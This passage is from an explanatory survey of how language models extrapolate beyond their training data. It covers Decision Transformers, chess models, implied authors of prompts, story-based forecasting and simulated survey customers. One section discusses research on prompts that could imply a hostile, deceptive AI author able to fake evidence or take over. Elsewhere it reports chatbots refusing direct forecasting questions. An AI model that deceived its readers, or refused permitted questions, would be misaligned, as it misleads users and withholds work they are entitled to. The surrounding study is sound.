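A cap of that size covers the northern hemisphere and another 30 degrees beyond the equator, so some of its tasks already point south. A network can therefore extrapolate well beyond the values in its training data, but only if those data already vary a good deal in the direction of the extrapolation. For the doctors' letters, this suggests that training data from a few partly comparable worlds would help more than data from any number of additional clinics in ours.

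### How the task results have held up

The switch from memorising to generalising has proved robust. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it in every setting tested, including drawing balls from urns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that it persists when the training tasks have more structure, and that where it occurs does not depend on the test tasks.

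*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) extends the theory. It defines diversity through low-dimensional subspaces, which are thin slices through the space of tasks, and shows that enough diversity can let a model generalise to regions that had zero probability in the training data. However, the tasks in this theory share a structure, which the network learns before it learns what distinguishes them. A world requested in a prompt may not share enough structure with ours for this kind of generalisation.

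*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a model that learns from artificial documents, each generated from a mixture of topics. Above a threshold of diversity, the model first develops the flexible solution, but later replaces it with one specialised for the training topics. Greater diversity makes the flexible solution last longer. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold, even when they trained some of their networks four times as long, but still longer training might produce one. So it remains unclear whether flexibility gained from diverse data is permanent.

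### Asking for a higher score than any in the data

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated game playing as a kind of text prediction. Each training record listed, for every step, the points still to come, the situation and the player's action. To use the network, a person writes the wanted score at the start, and this number conditions the output much as a prompt would. The network continues with the actions that usually went with such a score in training. After each action, a program subtracts any points it earned from the wanted score.

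On every task tested, in video games and simulated robots, the network scored higher when asked for a higher score. In Seaquest, the researchers could ask for more than the best score in the data, and they took this as evidence that the network can "sometimes" extrapolate. But the data left plenty of room for improvement. In the main comparison, the network scored 2.5 on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100, while a network that only imitated the data scored 2.1.

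In another task, a player has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. Random moves succeed 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, a network succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success. A second network, trained to imitate only the successful attempts, reached 95.1%, so asking for success seems to have worked mainly by getting the first network to imitate those roughly 300 attempts. The first network did much better than the average attempt in its training data, but no better than the best ones.

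The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names trajectory stitching, which means joining the good beginning of one record to the good ending of another, as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. The book also covers later variants designed to address it.

### When a good outcome is luck

Suppose 100,000 people have $10 each. Half of them buy a lottery ticket with a 1 in 200 chance of paying $1,000, and the other half put their money in a savings account, where it grows to $11.

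| Choice | People | End with $1,000 | End with $11 | End with nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 50,000 | 250 | 0 | 49,750 | $5 |
| Savings | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | $11 |

Someone trains a model on these records and asks for one that ends with $1,000. Only 250 records do, and all of them begin with a ticket, so the model buys a ticket. This leaves $5 on average, whereas a request for $11 would have led the model to the savings account and produced $11.

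The model's prediction is perfectly accurate. Among people who ended with $1,000, the share who bought a ticket is

$$p(\text{ticket} \mid \$1{,}000) = 1$$

but someone deciding what to do needs the chance of $1,000 after buying one:

$$p(\$1{,}000 \mid do(\text{ticket})) = 0.005$$

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that this affects Decision Transformers whenever chance plays a part in the outcome. In their example, the training records contain three actions in equal numbers. One always scores 1 point. Another scores 1 point half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among records that end with 1 point, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the gamble. A model asked for 1 point imitates those records, so it averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, although the safe action would always have scored 1.

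More data does not solve the problem. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the ordinary network won at most about 57% of games, and training it on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them brought no improvement.

Paster and colleagues proved that a model can reliably deliver a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome does not change the odds of the chance events along the way. The lottery fails this test because a ticket wins 1 time in 200 overall, but every time among people who ended with $1,000. The researchers instead group records by what the player did, average each group's results and ask the model for an average. Ticket buyers average $5 and savers $11, so a request for the highest average leads to the savings account. The method raised the 2048 result to 81%. It depends on a decent model of how the game responds to each action, and the researchers tested it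 only on scores.

People often ask language models for examples of success, such as a winning grant application or a forecast by someone who got the last crisis right. If a prompt asked for a letter from a doctor whose pneumonia patients all survived without antibiotics, the model would probably draw on accounts of mild cases, lucky doctors and some exaggeration. The treatment described in the letter would have come before recovery, which is weak evidence that it causes recovery. The published record makes this problem worse because people write up their successes more often than their failures.

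### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A model can outperform every person it learned from even when the prompt doesn't ask for a high score. If three chess players each blunder in a different one of three positions, each finds the right move in the other two. A model trained on their games gives the right move a probability of 2/3 in every position, so it does no better than the players if it samples its moves.

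But a user can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable option. Near zero, the model always picks that option, which amounts to a majority vote among the players and here gives the right move in all three positions.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with real chess games. They trained networks on games by players below a certain rating, taken from a collection of about a billion Lichess games. They never gave the networks the ratings, the rules or a view of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. For the 1000 network, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average. In a few positions the gain was over five points, and those positions probably decided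 the games.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. In their account, a weak player may play like a stronger one who makes random errors, but players rated 1500 do not simply play like players rated 2000 who make random errors. They found that the variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. This fits their explanation, though three datasets are limited evidence.

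A majority vote can only remove errors that most people don't make. If nearly all doctors in 1890 recommended the same useless treatment, a low temperature would make a model recommend it more consistently. A low temperature could also suppress a minority point of view or an unusual world that someone wants the model to write from. Zhang and colleagues write that their results show the removal of errors and provide no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

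*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this error removal alongside two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from, skill selection and skill generalization. In its experiments, simulated experts each knew part of a network of facts, and several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model surpass them. Surpassing the experts this way is closer to what a user wants from another world than a majority vote is, but the facts still have to come from the experts.

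### What carries over to large models

These networks are very small. Yadlowsky and colleagues used networks with 9.5 million weights, and the chess networks had 50 million. Most were trained on data that contained no sentences, and none went through post-training. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried giving the network numbers as tokens, as a language model would receive them, but it barely learned.

The exact thresholds are unlikely to carry over to models trained on web text, partly because nobody has a good way to count the tasks in it. The thresholds also varied between networks in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues. A network with four layers needed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks before it generalised, while the main network, which had eight wider layers, needed at least four times as many. A larger network is therefore not necessarily more flexible, perhaps because it can memorise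 more.

Particular failures may not carry over to large language models either. A large language model was trained on mathematics textbooks in which people add lines to waves, and it can write out the calculation before it answers. Its training text will have other gaps, but they are harder to find than one a researcher made on purpose. Misra and Mahowald also tested two larger models on AANNs. GPT-2 XL passed 78% of the items and Llama-2-7B passed 83%, but nobody had removed the construction from their training text, so these figures show only that the models have learned it. Retraining such a model without one construction is expensive.

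Zhang and colleagues found evidence of the temperature effect in language at a larger scale. Lower temperatures improved answers to reading questions in language models with between 163 million and 7 billion weights.

Limits that come from the data are more likely to persist than limits that come from the network. The theorem by Paster and colleagues already assumes unlimited data and a model that predicts perfectly. In the lottery example, a larger model would learn the records more accurately but would still buy the ticket when asked for $1,000. It could avoid this if its training text also explained how lotteries work and it used that knowledge to choose the action. But then it would no longer be just continuing the kind of record that ends in a win.

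## Working out which author the prompt implies

Even if a model has learned enough to predict some developments in medicine beyond its training text, a prompt may not bring that knowledge out. Suppose somebody types "Annual report of the county hospital, 2050" and asks the model to continue. No hospital has written that report yet, but people today have other reasons to put 2050 in a heading. A novelist may set a chapter in that year, a health ministry may project how many nurses it will need by then, and a forum member may post an April Fools' hoax. The model's continuation depends on the implied author, the kind of writer and situation it infers from the prompt.

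### The odds against a genuine text

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 10,000 texts in a model's distribution is fiction dated 2050 and one in every billion is a genuine text from 2050. The genuine share may be above zero even though the training text ends long before 2050, because the model may not have learned exactly when collection stopped. If the prompt contains only a heading dated 2050, the text is 100,000 times as likely to be fiction as to be genuine.

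Further details change these odds. If the details $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are independent of one another, each multiplies the odds by its own ratio:

$$\frac{p(\text{genuine} \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{p(\text{fiction} \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(d_i \mid \text{genuine})}{p(d_i \mid \text{fiction})}$$

A detail that is twice as likely in genuine text doubles the odds that the text is genuine, which is one bit of evidence. Sixteen such details multiply the odds by 65,536 and seventeen by 131,072, so it takes about 17 to reach even odds. Seven more would raise the odds to 168 to 1 in favor of genuine text.

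Seventeen independent details are hard to find. A letterhead, a telephone number and a charity registration number may together be little more evidence than one of them alone, because a novelist who invents one will probably invent the others. Some details even make it more likely that the text is fiction. Hospital staff in 2050 would have no reason to explain in an annual report that doctors cured most cancers in 2041, because every reader would know. If that sentence is eight times as common in fiction, it cancels three good details. Prompt writers are often tempted to add such sentences to make sure the model gets the world right.

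Ten pages of staffing tables make a novel unlikely, but they fit the ministry's projection very well, so the projection remains a rival explanation.

If the prior probability that the text is genuine is zero, no amount of detail in the prompt can raise it. Added details only raise the probability of whichever present-day author fits them best, perhaps a careful novelist who includes staffing tables.

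### A prompt as something a camera recorded

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines in detail how a prompt might affect a model that guesses at hidden causes in this way. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of cameras will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training text, in which people write, websites publish, a crawler collects the pages and developers filter them. To predict the result well, a model needs some representation of both the world and the camera.

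On this view, a prompt conditions the model on the camera having recorded certain words. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, and it can't directly set a fact about the world. Their example is a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen displaying a diamond in front of the camera, the picture still shows a diamond. Similarly, the sentence "our hospital lost no patients to infection in 2050" could enter the training text because it was true or because somebody made it up.

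A model infers the circumstances behind a prompt partly from what else it has learned. In Hubinger's example, the prompt is a report that he has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A model trained on more text about him would have learned that he grew up there, and might instead infer that there had been an earthquake. The same prompt can therefore lead two models to write from different worlds.

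The date of a text is another hidden cause that the model has to estimate. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of early 2023 mostly wrote what someone today would post under a future date, without really predicting the future. GPT-3.5, for instance, tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when the instructions said otherwise. When they asked one version of it to judge whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates.

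That is weak evidence that the model treated future text as fiction, and Hubinger and colleagues believed it only weakly. The same article might fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100. A story about snow in New York in July also passed, as did one about success in the midterm elections in years that had none. If the model misses snow in July, it may not be checking authenticity in any useful sense. Hubinger and colleagues had planned to include an example in which a future date seemed to improve the output, but removed it after further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

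Naming a source had a more visible effect. Under the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 first wrote that no single solution existed. When Hubinger and colleagues put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, naming a research group in the field, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution but described it only in general terms. The new heading led the model to write as an author who claimed more, but the researchers note that they could not tell whether this was its best attempt at the problem.

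### Giving the model better evidence

Several proposals by Hubinger and colleagues would make genuine text easier to tell from imitations. Developers could label every training document with its true date and web address, so that a user could later ask for a text from a particular site dated 2050. A reliable label could provide as much evidence as many small details. If every genuine text carried the right label and only one piece of fiction in a million did, the label would change the odds that a text is genuine from 100,000 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour. Hubinger and colleagues add that developers would have to keep false labels out of training and make that commitment obvious to the model.

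Developers could also train on documents in date order. The model would then predict later text from earlier text throughout training, though mostly over short gaps in time.

A user could also add observations to the prompt. For a textbook that claims to solve alignment, Hubinger and colleagues suggested showing that it was online on several days other than 1 April, that independent experts analysed it, that reliable newspapers reported it, and that known researchers endorsed it with cryptographic signatures. They expected enough such evidence to deal with fiction and parody in the long run.

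But most users can't give a model this evidence in a reliable form. Anyone can type "New York Times" or the newspaper's web address at the top of a prompt, even if the text that follows never appeared on its website.

Adding more evidence can also backfire. Training text now includes many prompts written for language models, so the best explanation for a very unlikely set of observations may be that somebody is writing a prompt. The most probable continuation is then more of the prompt. If the observations contradict one another or the laws of physics, the model may treat them as events in a film.

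### When the likeliest author is an AI

A request for unusually good work can imply that an AI produced it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other fields as AI improves, so that a prompt for brilliant research increasingly implies an AI author. This is dangerous if that AI would want to deceive its readers.

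Wentworth had made a similar point about the plan described earlier, asking for one of his own posts from 2050. If the model extrapolates badly, the post contains nothing new. If the model extrapolates very well and an AI will take over before 2050, the model predicts what that AI would write while pretending to be Wentworth. A useful model has to fall between these extremes, and he did not know how wide that range was or whether it was wide enough.

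The model only needs to represent the possibility that such an AI exists. It does not need examples of one in its training text, and it does not need to be very capable itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does their best to act exactly as a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would. Following that researcher's advice would be unsafe, even though they have only human abilities.

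Hubinger and colleagues also found that an unlikely prompt can imply that a hidden AI already exists. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence exists today. They assume that such an AI could fake any observation and guess which ones a user would ask for, so the observation in the prompt is nearly certain if the AI exists. If people had a 1 in 100 chance of producing the requested result themselves, the probability that the AI produced it is only about 1%. If people had a 1 in a million chance, the AI is 100 times as likely as people to have produced it.

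This argument assumes that the model assigns fairly accurate probabilities to hidden causes, and there is little direct evidence that it does. Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write an article on the future of AI, and it ended by crediting the text to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the start instead, it gave the name Sophia. The article may have read like the work of an AI, but the model's fine-tuning could also have biased it towards describing itself as one.

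The main proposals try to make an AI author less likely. The prompt could report that a disaster destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or that AI research went into a long slump. It could also describe a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survived to continue their work for decades. But if the model assigns nuclear war a much lower probability than the user does, the report of a war may itself look like something an AI faked.

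A user could also ask for research from only the next few months, which leaves less time for somebody to build a dangerous AI. But a large result is then less likely to come from people, so it is safer to ask for small pieces of work in many separate runs. Feeding the results of one run into the next would bring the problem back, because a year of research is very unlikely to appear overnight. Many separate runs also carry a risk, because if each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting a hostile AI, a user should expect one such case in every thousand runs.

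None of this removes the problem completely. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works best where it is least needed, because predictions of the future are fairly safe only if dangerous AI is unlikely in that future. They also think that prompting for anything beyond what a human society could conceivably produce practically guarantees an AI author.

This conflicts with a plan that Arun Jose had analysed earlier, with Hubinger as his mentor, and had credited to janus. Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* suggested that a powerful enough model could simulate a world with a superhuman alignment researcher. He expected this to be safer than using an AI that pursues goals, because a generative model produces outcomes according to their likelihood. For example, when asked for a lot of paperclips, it describes someone buying them at a shop rather than a machine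 turning everything into paperclips.

Hubinger and colleagues also start from likelihood, but their reasoning leads to the opposite result for Jose's request. People buy paperclips every day, but nobody has met a superhuman alignment researcher, so the most likely author of such research may well be an AI. Jose recognised that the simulated researcher might be deceptive, and might even find evidence that it was in a simulation and try to influence the world outside. He suggested adding conditions, such as describing the researcher as very sceptical that the world is a simulation, but noted that each extra condition could move the imagined world further from the real one.

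### How an unlikely world comes about

Wentworth measured the difficulty in bits. Suppose a future model concludes that humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI. Since $2^5 = 32$, humanity needs 5 bits of improvement on its current path. A 1-in-a-million chance corresponds to about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. He argued that imitating human researchers can supply only a limited number of bits, and that the more bits humanity needs, the further the model has to go beyond its training text.

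He was also concerned about how the model would meet such a condition. When survival has a probability of one in a million, other events about as improbable become serious explanations for it. An asteroid might end civilisation before anyone builds the AI, or aliens might intervene. If careful research saves humanity with a probability of 1 in 10 million and disasters stop AI with a probability of 9 in 10 million, then nine times out of ten a prompt that reports only that no AI ever took over leads the model to a world where a disaster stopped AI. If the chance of survival were 1 in 32, the same disasters would account for about 0.003% of the surviving worlds, and the user could ignore them.

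Jose illustrates the same risk with the time travel in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel. A character sets things up so that the only consistent outcome seems to be a note from the future with the right password. The note that arrives reads "Do not mess with time", which is also consistent and much simpler.

Wentworth concluded that a user who needs many bits would have to specify the world in detail, and that a broad statement such as "AI does not take over" would not be enough. A reader replied that this might be easier than it sounds, because an unlikely world doesn't always need a strange cause. The reader gave the example of weather that changes an election and so leads to strict AI laws. Even if a model could follow that chain of causes, which was the earlier question, it might not accept the chain as ordinary.

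Suppose it rains on half of all days and each day is independent of the last. Any particular sequence of rainy and sunny days over 20 days then has a probability of about one in a million, or 20 bits of improbability. Wentworth's improbable survival has the same 20 bits, but the weather record doesn't call for aliens as an explanation, because some such sequence had to occur. An improbable observation favors another explanation only to the extent that the other explanation predicts it better.

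The reader used coins to show where this can go wrong. Suppose ten coins on a table all show heads. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,024. If people arrange their coins 1% of the time, and choose all heads in half of those cases, the odds are about 5 to 1 that somebody arranged these. Any particular mixed row of heads and tails is just as improbable by chance, but few people would choose it, so it gives little reason to suspect that somebody arranged the coins.

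A run of weather that happens to put the right politicians in office lies between these cases. Each day's weather looks ordinary, but the overall pattern serves a purpose, and the reader accepted that a model might suspect an AI of controlling it. The method helps only if the reported events reduce the probability of a dangerous AI faster than they reduce the probability of the world as a whole. Strict AI laws count in the method's favour because an AI that wanted power would be unlikely to arrange for them. But under Hubinger and colleagues' assumption, an AI that could guess the user's prompt might fake even that evidence. Nobody has measured what probabilities a real model would assign to these explanations.

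### Forecasts from stories set in the future

Forecasts offer a simpler way to test the effect of an implied author, because researchers can check them against events. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested ChatGPT in spring 2023, when its training text ended in September 2021. They asked directly who was most likely to win each of five awards at the March 2022 Oscars. They also asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter announces the winner. Both prompts listed the nominees. Two research assistants ran each prompt 100 times in total, with these percentages of correct answers:

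| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor, Will Smith | 17 | 80 | 19 | 97 |
| Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 1 | 2 | 25 | 100 |
| Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 34 | 73 | 35 | 99 |
| Best Actress, Jessica Chastain | 0 | 0 | 13 | 42 |
| Best Picture, *CODA* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The difference is large, but much of it comes from refusals to answer the direct question. For Best Actor, GPT-4 refused in almost half of the trials and named several people in another 26%. Its single-name answers were Smith 19 times and Denzel Washington 7 times, so 73% of them were correct. The story mostly made GPT-4 give a single name more often, and Smith was already its most common answer. Refusals explain less of the result for Best Actress, where only about a fifth of the single-name answers to the direct question were Chastain.

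The experiment also covers only five outcomes, because repeated trials on the same award aren't separate forecasts. Later news might have leaked into the models, although they failed to name the winner of a 2022 basketball championship, that year's lottery numbers or the most successful films of early 2022, which is evidence against a leak. Still, getting Kotsur right every time is a striking result for a model whose training text stopped before that season's awards began.

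The experiment with economic data shows the effect of changing the author more clearly. When asked directly for future inflation and unemployment, both models refused every time. Pham and Cunningham then asked for a scene in which an economics professor reads out the monthly figures to students, and most of the inflation figures were wrong. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, GPT-4's guesses varied widely, and in every month their range included the inflation that American consumers expected in a regular survey. The guesses were closer to these expectations than to actual inflation. The story may have produced a reasonable forecast by drawing on what people in 2021 believed about the coming year.

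Adding a true fact about that future to the prompt made the forecasts worse. When the prompt mentioned Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the Powell character GPT-4 wrote gave lower inflation figures, although actual inflation was high.

For a later version of the study, *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024), Pham and Cunningham repeated the tests in May 2024, after OpenAI had added text up to December 2023 to GPT-4's training data. The model could now have learned the Oscar results from news reports. It named *CODA* as Best Picture in every trial with the story prompt, but in only 2% of trials with the direct prompt. The story prompt brought out something the model had already learned, so no extrapolation was necessary. The low scores for direct questions in 2023 may partly reflect how the chatbot handled such questions, rather than what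 it could predict.

In a larger test with newer models, story prompts usually reduced accuracy. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after their knowledge cutoffs, along with summaries of recent news. In the direct prompt, Lu told the model it was an expert forecaster. In the story prompt, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the result.

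Lu scored the forecasts by the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the script. OpenAI's o3, the best at direct forecasts, went from 0.135 to 0.199. On another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news before the outcomes were known, ten of the twelve did worse.

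The wording of the script prompt shows one reason why. It had to specify that the two forecasters were never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote a scene in which Silver and Tetlock discovered that their prediction was wrong and sighed that such is life. That is a good scene about forecasters, written as an author who cares about the scene would write it.

The two studies differ in their models, questions and use of news, so they do not directly contradict each other. A likely explanation is that fiction helped when a chatbot would otherwise avoid the question, and got in the way when the model was already willing to answer. Other prompts that ask a model to imagine possible futures have shown little effect. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many forecasting prompts, including two that had the model analyse hypothetical scenarios.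 Neither changed accuracy after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### When real news looks like fiction

A text dated 2050 is more likely to be a novelist's work than genuine, and the same odds can lead a model to reject true reports of recent events. On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. That morning the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Another reply stated that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and attributed the claims to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

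Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT also attributed the user's supposed mistake to sensational headlines and social media, and suggested that people had confused sanctions or criminal charges with an actual invasion. These would have been sensible guesses a month earlier, when anyone who wrote that American troops had captured Maduro was probably spreading a rumour or making something up. Claude and Google's chatbot answered the same question correctly.

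An old knowledge cutoff can't be the whole explanation. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked ChatGPT the same question two days later. This time it searched the web and answered correctly, although OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. The Tow Center therefore blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. A search adds independent news reports to the prompt, much like the extra observations that Hubinger and colleagues recommend. However, it can only find reports that already exist.

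## Changing facts or rules in the prompt

A heading dated 2050 leads a model to infer who wrote the text. An ordinary fact in a prompt can lead to the same kind of inference, even when the user meant to change only that fact. For example, if a prompt raises the price of a bottle of wine, the model may also set the shop on a richer street.

### Observing a price and setting a price

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. At the first, someone observes a fact and asks what usually goes with it. At the second, called intervention, someone sets the fact to a chosen value and asks what follows. At the third, someone knows how a case turned out and asks what would have happened if one thing had been different. Pearl calls only the third kind of question a counterfactual, but many papers on language models use the word for any imagined change.

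Suppose a town has equal numbers of wealthy and ordinary shops, and every shop gets the same number of visitors.

| Kind of shop | Chance of a high price | Visitors who buy at a high price | Visitors who buy at a low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 40% |

A high price reduces sales in both kinds of shop, from 70% of visitors to 60% in wealthy shops and from 40% to 20% in the others. But 80% of the shops with high prices are wealthy, so high-priced shops as a group sell to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20, or 52% of visitors. Only 20% of the shops with low prices are wealthy, so that group sells to 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40, or 46%. Anyone who read the town's sales records would therefore see higher sales at higher prices.

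Now let a coin toss decide every shop's price. Half the shops at each price are then wealthy, and sales are 40% at high prices and 55% at low ones. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the shops:

$$P(\text{buy} \mid \text{high}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{high})\, P(\text{buy} \mid \text{high}, s) = 0.52$$

$$P(\text{buy} \mid do(\text{high})) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, P(\text{buy} \mid \text{high}, s) = 0.40$$

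A third-level question is whether a visitor who saw a high price in an ordinary shop and left without buying would have bought at the low price. In that shop, 20% of visitors buy at the high price and 40% buy at the low one. If everyone who buys at the high price would also buy at the low one, the extra 20% come from the 80% who leave at the high price, so the chance that she would have bought is one in four. But some people may take a high price as a sign of quality and distrust a low one. In the extreme case, the two groups of buyers don't overlap, and the chance is one in two. Sales at each price are the same in both cases, so even a perfect price experiment can't show which is true.

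Text that mentions only prices and sales doesn't settle the second question either. Another town might have just one kind of shop, where a high price causes sales to rise from 46% to 52% because people trust high prices. Its records would have the same two percentages, and a model trained on more of those records would only learn the percentages more exactly. But if the records also name the kind of shop, and nothing else affects both price and sales, a reader can reweight them as in the clinic example. A published report of a price experiment would give the 40% and the 55% directly.

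A large model may well have learned from its training text that high prices put people off. Whether its output reflects this depends on how it interprets the prompt. "The price is high. Does the visitor buy?" could refer to a price that the shopkeeper chose for a reason, or to one set high regardless of such reasons. Most prices in the training text are of the first kind, which favours the first interpretation.

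### Simulated customers

Companies and researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents because simulated customers are cheap and always available. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) describes the early results as mixed. Across 70 American studies, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were too large. In another project, simulations reproduced only about half of the effects found in 11 behavioural economics experiments.

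For their own test, Gui and Toubia chose 40 supermarket products. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each product at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and repeated the question 50 times at each price. They also surveyed about 1,000 Americans, with prices chosen at random. The real people bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought most at middling prices, so over part of the range a higher price increased sales. The pattern remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which shops rarely charge.

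They also had the model fill in other details of the scene. When the price was higher, the model gave a higher price for a competing brand, a later expiry date and a higher price on the customer's last visit. Today's price can't change what the customer paid last time, so the model had apparently inferred an expensive shop, which would probably have charged a lot then too.

Gui and Toubia prove that if the same prompt stands for two questions with different right answers, no model can get both right. A better model therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, and a longer prompt can make it worse. Their example is a customer who has read an article about sugar and sees a taxed pack of Coke at $4.99. The experiment could be about the price, the article or the sugar.

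The usual remedy is to describe the customer more fully. Gui and Toubia created 500 customers for each product, with details such as age, income and occupation. This brought the results only somewhat closer to the survey. They then fixed the price of a competing soft drink at $8.26. The simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused it if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't know what the other brand costs, but once the prompt mentioned the price, it determined the model's answers.

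Gui and Toubia tested simulated purchases against survey data on real people and found that extra detail can soon stop helping. With 14 demographic facts about each person, the simulated purchase rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced the error to 9.7 points. Gui and Toubia then added facts about patience, attitudes to risk, numeracy and other traits, and by 25 facts the error was back to about 20 points.

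They recommend telling the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees one price and doesn't know how it was chosen. In the shop example, a random price is equally likely in either kind of shop, so it doesn't help the model infer which one the visitor is in, and the answer should move from 52% to 40%. All the GPT models they tried became more accurate, by between 1% and over 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 53 points to 40, which is still too large for most purposes. The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, so the explanation of the experiment may not account for the whole gain.

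Fine-tuning on the survey answers helped much more. Gui and Toubia left out one group of products at a time, such as drinks, and tested the fine-tuned model on that group. The error was 13.4 points when neither the training prompts nor the test prompts explained the experiment, and 11.3 when both did. They then mixed 10,000 Amazon purchases into the training data, which added no examples of people deciding not to buy. This raised the error to 23.3 points without the explanation but only to 12.0 with it. However, this kind of fine-tuning needs real survey answers, which can't be collected for a world that never existed.

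### When the simulated person changes too

Longer simulations have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The prompt begins with his age and sex, but the model fills in everything else about him after processing the coach's words. If the coach uses technical language, the model may write him as a serious athlete, and if the coach keeps to generalities, it may write him as someone less active. If he likes the second coach better, that may only be because the model has written him as easier to please.

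To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about something that the treatment can't change, such as race or citizenship. They compare the answers $z$ under the two treatments, $A = 1$ and $A = 0$, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z \left| P(z \mid A=1) - P(z \mid A=0) \right|$$

This distance is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have no answers in common. In the shop example, the question could be which kind of shop the visitor is in. The answer is "wealthy" 80% of the time at high prices and 20% at low prices, so the distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. A real experiment with many shops would give a distance close to 0.

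Lin and colleagues ran this check in two settings. In one, simulated people read a leading statement before answering a political survey question. In the other, they talked to an assistant that spoke well or badly of a particular book or film. For most models, the two groups differed substantially. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little difference, perhaps because they are worse at inferring what kind of person would have such a conversation. If so, the problem may grow as models improve.

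As a remedy, they asked the simulated person more questions, added some of the answers to the description used under both treatments, and ran everything again. In the survey setting, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the groups less alike for several models. Adding religion and answers to questions closely related to the topic made them more alike. In the conversations, GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed whatever they added. The measured effect of the treatment usually shifted over the first few rounds and then settled.

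Extra detail made Gui and Toubia's predictions worse after a point, but it mostly made Lin and colleagues' two simulated groups more alike. These findings are compatible because Lin and colleagues measured whether the groups matched each other, not whether either group behaved like real people. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of causal inference, still lists how well simulated experiments perform in realistic settings as an open question.

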